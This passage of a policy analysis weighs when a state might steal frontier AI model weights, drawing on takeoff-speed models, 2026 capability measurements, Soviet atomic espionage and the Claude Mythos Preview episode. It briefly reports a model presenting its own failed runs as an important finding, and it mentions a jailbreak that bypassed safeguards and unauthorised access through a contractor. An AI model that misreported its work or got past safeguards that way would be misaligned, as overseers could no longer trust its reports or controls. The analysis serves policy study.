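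Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress could also produce a decisive advantage. He assumed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano had predicted, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them all, as if the Germany of 1939 had attacked the world of 1910. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over.

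Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose that a leading company has 100 secret ideas and that its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to catch up. If discoveries that everyone can use then make progress ten times faster, the same lead lasts only about five weeks. Kokotajlo compares this kind of progress to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally. By contrast, if two identical cars enter a highway three seconds apart and each accelerates under its own power, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows.

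A lead therefore lasts only if most of the acceleration comes from inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing about 30 percent of all strategically relevant research at the start of the change could probably gain a decisive advantage.

AI that does AI research could be such a private source of speed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson of the research group Forethought assume that AI does all the research on AI software while the number of computers stays fixed. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Better software amounts to more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If *r* is 2 and the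 first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months.

A small lead compounds under these conditions. With *r* at 2, a laboratory that starts six months late is one doubling behind when it begins and more than two doublings behind nine months later. Eth and Davidson thought it plausible that *r* exceeds 1, though the evidence was thin. In a companion paper, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. On this view, a state would want to steal the first model that can continue the research by itself.

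However, even a very fast change can be spread over many models. An earlier model of Davidson's, discussed in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, has AI going from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. A developer that finishes a new generation every four months would produce a dozen over those four years. The total change would be enormous, but a thief would have trouble telling which of the twelve was decisive.

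### Wonder weapons and nuclear forces

A model could also be decisive without providing a lasting lead. If it let a state win a war in one blow, that state would not care that its stolen model would be obsolete a few months later. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon." His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer networks that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike." The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used.

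But the model alone would not be the weapon. Mitre urged the US government to look for ways AI could lead to one, and that search requires enough computing power, suitable networks and military staff who experiment with the technology. A state that stole the model would still have to do the same work. Another of Mitre's five problems is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI at scale, in which case no single generation of model would have to be decisive.

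Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that even a very successful cyber strike would settle a contest between great powers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that AI is unlikely to free a state from the fear of retaliation. An attacker would need to be confident of stopping nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once, and the opponent would keep adapting to prevent that. Even when the United States alone had the bomb, from 1945 to 1949, it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, although its early arsenal was small.

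The most detailed case for worrying comes from OpenAI staff. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. AI could upset nuclear deterrence in this way, but a state that stole the 2030 model would still need to do ten years of research and then place a great many sensors in the ocean, and its rival would have years to respond.

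Pruet and colleagues also explain how a smooth improvement in AI could abruptly change who wins. Some military plans contain a trap, a move that looks attractive until its consequences appear several steps later. If a trap closes on the seventh step, a planner that can look only six steps ahead will walk into it, while one that can look seven ahead will avoid it and can set one for the other side. That extra step of foresight would then matter much more than the five before it. The argument is convincing for a board game, where both players see every piece. In a war, bad information and chance limit how far ahead anyone can plan, so the threshold would probably be much less sharp.

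### Invention and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden advantage in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing better AI from developing useful products and from getting people and organizations to adopt them. Adoption can go only as fast as organizations change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and work around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well. Their argument implies that a generation of model could be decisive only if a state could use it to great effect without first reorganizing anything.

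Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of earlier industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies, regardless of who invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technology than at adopting it. If so, stolen weights would give China more technology but do little to help it adopt that technology across its economy.

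Ding's judgment of China may be out of date for AI. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes a government program to spread AI across the Chinese state and economy, and a Tencent chatbot that passed 50 million daily users during one holiday. But chatbot use is a weak measure of what an army or a factory can do with AI. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

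Arguments that slow adoption keeps any one model from being decisive are persuasive for economies and armies, but weaker for AI research and cyber operations, the two uses that would make a model most tempting to steal. An AI company can use its own model for research without persuading anyone else to reorganize, and an intelligence service can start looking for software flaws with a small team. A model could therefore be decisive in either area within a year, even if it took decades to transform the economy.

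### The measurements of late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

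Jaeho Lee gives a different baseline in another Epoch page, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, which would make the advance nearly seven months. Epoch may have recalculated the scale between the two publications, in which case the older score can't be compared with the newer one.

On either figure, the advance fell within Kokotajlo's range of four months to three years. Anthropic released the model on November 9, but OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied it by November 17, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the two. Both companies are American, so the tie did not bring China any closer. But it suggests that neither company had discovered something the other lacked, and it meant that a thief could steal an equally good model from either one.

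The leading model also wasn't the best at everything. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in second place, scored three points higher in software engineering. A state that wanted a model to speed up AI research might have done better to steal Claude Fable 5.1.

METR's measurements also show steady, rapid growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November. A rival seven months behind would have models that manage tasks only about a quarter as long. If the trend continues, it will take about nine more months for models to manage tasks that take a skilled person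 a month. They could pass many important thresholds along the way without any visible jump in the curve.

In hacking, the field of Mitre's example, a freely available model had nearly caught up with a restricted one. seldon.report's *6 November 2026* (2026) summarizes a *Wired* story about simulated break-ins to corporate networks. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81 percent. The DeepSeek model used $2 to $3 worth of tokens, and Daybreak used $17 to $46 worth. Simulated networks are easier to break into than a well-defended real one, and the American companies probably have stronger unreleased models. But a state has less reason to steal a model for hacking if it can download one almost as good.

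Remler warns against judging Chinese AI only by its distance from the American frontier, because a system that can run a cyber campaign unaided is dangerous even if a better one exists. The value of a stolen model may therefore depend on whether it passes a fixed threshold of capability. If the state's own companies will pass that threshold in seven months, the theft gives the state that capability seven months early, however impressive the model was when it was stolen.

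### What public scores can hide

The public measurements suggest that no single model released by late 2026 was decisive. They are much weaker evidence about models that companies do not release, or about the point when AI can do AI research with little human help.

One reason is that a small rise in a model's score can greatly change how people use it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their own workplace and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and a human would still have had to check and correct everything they produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models being tested.

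By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable simple chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. If a new generation did as well at designing experiments, it might score only a few points above its predecessor on the index, but its developer could run thousands of experiments without waiting for people to check them.

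Public models had not reached that point by November. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that Hong applies to employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also tried to design new evaluations for AI systems in METR's tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, whereas choosing what to research next depends more on judgment.

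The companies' internal models may be more advanced than their public ones. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the change of pace is clear only when the internal models are included. Someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting acceleration.

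Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Kokotajlo's argument depends on this kind of hoarding, and the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks some of its advantage is private.

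METR's estimate still falls well short of a runaway process. A developer working at twice the old pace gains a year of progress on its rivals every year, provided that they do not speed up too. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that at least one rival has. The parts of research that AI does not speed up may also limit further acceleration. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if writing code takes half of researchers' time, and each result needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double their output. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck of this kind that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

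AI could automate research gradually. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized the company for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. If successive models made research 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast, a state would gain from stealing any of them. It would then have to judge when waiting another few months was no longer worthwhile, which is harder than recognizing a single breakthrough.

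### Computers to run the stolen model

Kokotajlo's example of the German army of 1939 fighting the world of 1910 has a practical weakness. The army would soon run out of fuel and spare parts, because the industries that supplied them barely existed in 1910. Stolen weights similarly depend on data centers, which a thief can't copy.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the Chinese site ran only a stolen model, it could run about seven copies for every 100 that the American site could run. If research speed rose in proportion to the number of copies, the thief would work at about 7 percent of the American site's speed. If it rose only with the square root of that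 number, because many copies duplicate one another's work, the thief would reach about 26 percent.

The comparison covers one site in each country, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. China has other data centers, and copies of a finished model can run in many places at once. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how much AI output a whole country can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency. An attacker that waited could build data centers in the meantime, which would make a later theft more valuable than an early one even if the models did not improve.

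How much computing power the state needs depends on what it wants the model to do. Speeding up AI research takes an enormous number of model copies and experiments, while finding one usable flaw in a particular product may take very few. China's shortage of computing power is therefore a serious obstacle to gaining the compounding advantage that Forethought describes, but only a minor one to carrying out the cyber strike that Mitre describes.

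A state that couldn't run enough copies might also use its access for sabotage, which requires no data centers. Pruet and colleagues describe a contest in which the trailing country can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. When AI improves gradually, the trailing country loses more than it gains by attacking. When the leader is about to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, an attack becomes much more tempting. They do not consider theft, but the same access might serve for either purpose.

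### A decisive model that soon goes out of date

If progress remains as smooth as it has been in public measurements, the state has no particular moment to wait for. In the mathematical model, steady growth can make waiting look worthwhile at every step, which leaves the state with no point at which to stop waiting.

If AI research compounds instead, a well-timed theft could be extremely valuable, but the stolen copy would also become outdated sooner. The table shows how long a thief could use an unimproved copy before the developer was a year of ordinary progress ahead.

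| Speed of the developer's progress, relative to its ordinary pace | Time until the copy is a year of ordinary progress behind |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 12 months |
| 2 times, METR's estimate for Anthropic | 6 months |
| 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 50 times | 1 week |

A thief would keep improving the stolen model. Suppose the model lets its developer make progress at ten times the ordinary pace, and lets the thief, which has fewer computers, manage four times. Three months after the theft, the thief is 18 months of ordinary progress behind. Without the theft, it would have been 27 months behind even if it had started level with the developer. The theft is clearly worthwhile, but the thief still falls behind and would soon want to steal again. If it had as many computers as the developer, it would fall behind only by the time it took to get the model running. So the compounding that makes one generation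 so valuable helps a thief most if it already has nearly everything except the weights.

The state can escape this dilemma in two cases. In the first, progress jumps and then levels off, as in the earlier example of five successive models, perhaps because the remaining improvements become too hard even for AI. The 2026 figures show no sign of this.

The other is for the state to need the model only once, as in Mitre's cyber strike. A single use could be over before the copy was out of date, and it would not take many computers. The case for waiting is most plausible here, but hacking is also the ability in which freely available Chinese models had come close to a restricted American one by November 2026. A state waiting to steal such a cyber weapon may find that its own companies have built it first.

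## Soviet atomic espionage: early theft and secrecy as a clue

The closest historical parallel to a state stealing a decisive AI model is the Soviet Union's theft of atomic secrets in the 1940s. Soviet intelligence was collecting British research by the autumn of 1941, almost four years before the first nuclear test, and was still receiving secrets about American weapons in 1948. This early start seems to count against the critics' argument, although Soviet spies mostly took knowledge, which goes out of date more slowly than an AI model, and Soviet leaders did little with it for several years.

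### From the first reports to the first test

In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. A British committee called MAUD confirmed in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and the news reached Moscow within months. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that John Cairncross supplied the MAUD report and that it arrived in October. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes a September message about a British committee meeting and attributes it to Donald Maclean. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited as students in the 1930s. Shamberg places their recruitment early in the decade, before the discovery of nuclear fission.

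Moscow did not act at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and a bomb was at least two years away. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, thought the Cambridge spies' information was suspiciously good and might be a trap. Stalin also took the first reports for disinformation, according to Shamberg. But more reports arrived, some of them about German research, and on September 28, 1942, Stalin signed an order to resume work on uranium. The order, quoted in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), gave the Academy of Sciences six months to report on whether a bomb was possible.

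Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, first saw the British report about a year after it reached Moscow. He started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles. By April 1944 his laboratory employed 74 people, only 25 of them scientists. That September, after a month studying 3,000 pages of new material on foreign research, he complained to Beria that the Soviet situation was still "completely unsatisfactory."

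Stalin made the atomic bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The country tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

### Stealing early but spending late

The best-known Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist. He joined Peierls on the British bomb project in May 1941 and began passing information to the Soviets, according to *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020). In 1944 he went with a British delegation to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory of the American Manhattan Project, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, each gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

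The courier Harry Gold carried secrets from scientists to Soviet intelligence officers. The history blog Restricted Data explains that direct meetings would have drawn attention, because the authorities were watching both weapons scientists and Soviet officials.

At least one spy at Los Alamos stayed hidden for about 70 years. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him as Oscar Seborer, but were still waiting for files that would show exactly what he worked on. A theft of AI weights could likewise stay hidden for years.

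Soviet agents described the plutonium bomb before anyone knew it would work. They reported that a test was expected on July 10, 1945, with a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on July 16 and was several times as powerful as predicted.

Stalin waited for proof before paying for a bomb of his own. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, but by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000. Espionage cost little by comparison, and using spies did not quickly expose them. Fuchs passed on American research on the hydrogen bomb as late as 1948 and did not confess until January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, his stealth was probably almost as high as his persistence, so the Soviet Union had little reason to hold him back. He also became more valuable without any effort by Moscow, because his employers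 moved him closer to the center of the work.

The spying carried risks. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945, which exposed Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had given the Soviets a sample of uranium. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) concludes that Soviet spying in Canada had revealed nothing directly relevant to weapons design, yet the investigations that followed eventually led to Fuchs. A state that runs many spies can therefore lose its best one when a minor one is exposed. By the time Fuchs was caught, however, the Soviet Union already had the plutonium design.

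The Soviet Union would have gained little by waiting to steal a better design. A bomb design stays useful after a better one appears, because a bomb built from either can destroy a city. The British report was a year old when Kurchatov read it, and it still convinced him that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

Some of the spies wanted to prevent an American monopoly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Employees of a company about to build a decisive AI model might have a similar motive. If so, a state that had waited could gain new recruits just when it needed them, even if it had lost its old ones.

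### The missing physics papers

Physicists published freely at first, and the Soviet Union benefited. In 1940 Peierls published a paper on how to calculate the amount of material needed for a nuclear explosion. He and Frisch used it in their secret work for the British government. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper to estimate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium.

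According to Physics Today, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard had been trying since early 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold their results on fission. Journals eventually stopped publishing such results. Kovalchuk and colleagues date this to the end of 1940, and Shamberg to the autumn of 1941.

Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover a form of fission in 1940, was serving in the Soviet air force when he looked for new work on fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He inferred that these countries were secretly working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote first to Kurchatov and then to Stalin. The New York Review of Books dates the letter to Stalin to April, while Shamberg puts it in the middle of the year. Flyorov warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who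 was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, which spells his name differently.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States. But Germany's silence was just as complete, even though it had essentially decided not to build a bomb and its project probably never involved more than about 1,000 people. He could tell from the missing papers that governments took fission seriously, but not which of them was close to a weapon.

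Leonid Kvasnikov, who directed scientific espionage for Soviet foreign intelligence, noticed the same silence and was better placed to use it. Shamberg writes that Kvasnikov asked Soviet officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on. A vague clue like this can be enough for an intelligence service to decide where to look, even if it would not persuade a government to spend money.

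Soviet scientists had already tried to persuade their government without evidence of foreign programs. In a February 1941 letter, Maslov called for military work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Two months later, a reviewer rejected a bomb proposal by Maslov and a colleague on the grounds that practical use of fission was "a more or less distant prospect" (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941, Wilson Center). Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports from abroad with changing the Kremlin's mind.

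Even those reports led to only a small research project. The table compares what Soviet intelligence had learned with what finally prompted the government to act.

| What the spies had reported | What the government did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| Britain thought a bomb was feasible (autumn 1941) | Ordered a feasibility study (September 1942) | More secret reports, including some on Germany |
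| The design of the plutonium bomb (by mid-1945) | Began a crash program (August 1945) | Hiroshima |
| American hydrogen bomb research (1948) | Ordered a hydrogen bomb (February 1950) | President Truman's public announcement that the United States would build one |

Soviet physicists recommended building a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did not act until Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb program. A state could likewise have excellent spies in an AI company but not approve an expensive operation to steal a model until its importance was obvious to everyone. By then, the company might have a better model.

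A sudden stop in publication would also be harder to notice in AI, because the leading companies already publish little about their best methods. But restricted releases and published security policies give outsiders other clues.

### How much time the stolen secrets saved

Estimates of the time saved range from months to about two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, as reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimated that all the intelligence together saved about a year. Holloway thought it had saved "months or even years," according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

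Some of these judgments come from interested parties. Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, and they may prefer to credit its scientists. Russian intelligence had the opposite interest when it released wartime documents in 1992, apparently to improve its own reputation, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998). Shamberg complains that some Russian publications present the spies, rather than the scientists and engineers, as the fathers of the bomb.

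The estimates are also uncertain because a bomb required plutonium as well as a design. Suppose that Soviet physicists could have finished a design by 1948 on their own, or by 1946 with stolen plans. If they could not produce enough plutonium until 1949, the earlier design would not have brought the test forward. The intelligence probably helped more than that, since it influenced which production methods they tried. Fuchs also reported that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which ruled out the simplest kind of bomb. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium.

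Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov initially promised a bomb in 1947. Production problems then shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Uranium was another obstacle. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, writes that an organization run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. A Soviet mission to Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit the entire espionage effort with saving about the same amount of time, although a year saved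 on the reactor need not have meant a year saved on the bomb. The Soviet Union later found large deposits in its zone of Germany, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people searched for it.

The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage weapon three years later. Holloway concludes from a Soviet letter written just before the Soviet test that the designers had not copied the American device. The Soviet Union therefore caught up faster without a stolen design than it had with one after 1945, when catching up on the atomic bomb took 49 months. The later project had the advantage of an existing industry, but this supports Gordin's judgment that industry had been the main constraint.

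A state that steals unfinished research may also copy its mistakes. The hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1948 never worked, and it led part of the Soviet program in the wrong direction. The government showed the design to Zeldovich's group but not to a second group, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov devised a different bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

### What the American monopoly achieved

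The United States was the only nuclear power for just over four years. It used two bombs against Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. The bombs helped end the war, but Japan was already close to defeat and had no comparable weapon.

The monopoly was much less useful against the Soviet Union. Holloway says that Stalin had two priorities after Hiroshima, to build a bomb quickly and to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its own. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with "weak nerves." He accused his foreign minister of being too soft on the West, and he blockaded West Berlin while the monopoly lasted. He was careful to avoid war, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb, but also because the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people.

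The United States also didn't have enough bombs to be sure of winning a war. Holloway cites a study from Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that even the 1,000 or so bombs of 1953 would not have been enough. By 1957 the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have devastated the entire Soviet Union, but by then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. The United States lost its monopoly before its weapons could decide a war between the two countries.

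This is good evidence that inventing a decisive technology first does not guarantee winning a contest. It is weaker evidence that a determined government could not have exploited the monopoly, because the United States did not try to win by force. It was sending its soldiers home, and few people wanted another war. A decisive AI model might also become usable power faster than the bomb did, since its owner could run many copies on existing computers.

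American officials expected the monopoly to last much longer. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, early plans for containing the Soviet Union assumed it was about a decade away from a usable nuclear weapon. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet program would probably need 15 to 20 years. In September 1948, less than a year before the test, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet espionage but seems not to have taken it into account. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if it estimates its lead only from the research its rivals do themselves.

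If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American atomic monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1950 or 1951, perhaps into the Korean War, which began in June 1950. A longer monopoly might have made Stalin more cautious about Korea, but judging by the Sarov study, it would not have given the United States the means to win a war against the Soviet Union.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

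Soviet engineers needed four years and a new industry to build a bomb from the stolen plutonium design. If spies had obtained the design a year later, the first Soviet test might still have taken place in 1949, because the plutonium was not ready any sooner. A state with enough data centers could start using stolen model weights almost immediately, so the date of the theft matters more for weights than it did for the bomb design.

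The Soviet case is a closer match for the theft of algorithmic insights. These remain useful for later models, so a state has good reason to collect them early and continuously, as the Soviet Union did, even if it waits to steal the weights.

The first atomic bomb was also easier to recognize than a decisive AI model would be. Testing the bomb gave a clear result, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that it worked. AI companies produce a new model every few months, and no single test identifies the decisive one.

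But even an explosion can be hard to interpret from a distance. The American hydrogen test of November 1952 had a yield of about ten megatons, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Holloway found that Soviet officials were not sure it had been a hydrogen test and did not know how powerful it was. They identified the American tests of spring 1954 as hydrogen tests because Soviet aircraft were by then collecting radioactive debris. An AI company that uses a new model only on its own computers leaves no such debris for a foreign government to collect.

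## How outsiders could recognize the model worth stealing: Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, a foreign intelligence service had much more information to work with than Soviet officials had after the American hydrogen test of 1952. Anthropic announced in April that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills made it too dangerous for general release, and published a long report about it. Leaks, press stories and a US government order added more details over the next three months. One can use these records to work out what an outsider could have known about the model and when, almost to the day.

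### From internal use to the announcement

Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, early signs during training suggested that it would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behavior before allowing wide internal use. In February, a foreign service could have learned of the model only from an insider or by breaking into the company's systems.

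By March, other companies also knew about the model. Anthropic wrote on April 7 that many of its partners had already been using it for several weeks, so an informant at one of them could have reported the model's existence too.

The public first heard of the model by accident. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Unveils ‘Claude Mythos’* (2026) reports that on March 26 Fortune published information from almost 3,000 files Anthropic had left exposed online, and that the company confirmed the details. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says the files included a draft blog post about the model and internal comparisons of benchmark scores.

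Anthropic announced on April 7 that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company was sharing the model with 11 named organizations and more than 40 others through Project Glasswing, and it did not plan a general release.

The unauthorized group that got in through a contractor's access began using the model the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg story that describes them as members of a private online forum, one of whom worked for the contractor. They reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. If the source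 was right, a state with one recruit at such a contractor could have tried models the public had never heard of.

China's government may have reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported on May 12 that a member of a Chinese think tank had approached Anthropic at a conference in Singapore in April and asked for access to the model, and that the company had refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. China's embassy said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved. If the officials are right, China had recognized the model's importance by the end of April. The request also revealed China's interest to Anthropic, which a state about to steal the model would presumably want to avoid.

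### The June release and the export order

On June 2 Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a slightly stronger successor in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards that passed requests about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic does not allow use from China, but Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, have found ways around the ban. A foreign intelligence service could therefore probably test most of Fable 5's abilities, but not the hacking skills it would care about most.

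On June 12 the US government cut off foreign access to both versions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put them under export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

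The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

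Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarizes a Washington Post account that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more and took several days to name them. Among the additions, the White House found a South Korean telephone company that it suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom. South Korea's three main operators denied involvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

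*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a more serious but unconfirmed allegation. One unnamed person said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Even if the suspicion was correct, the group could have used the model without having its weights.

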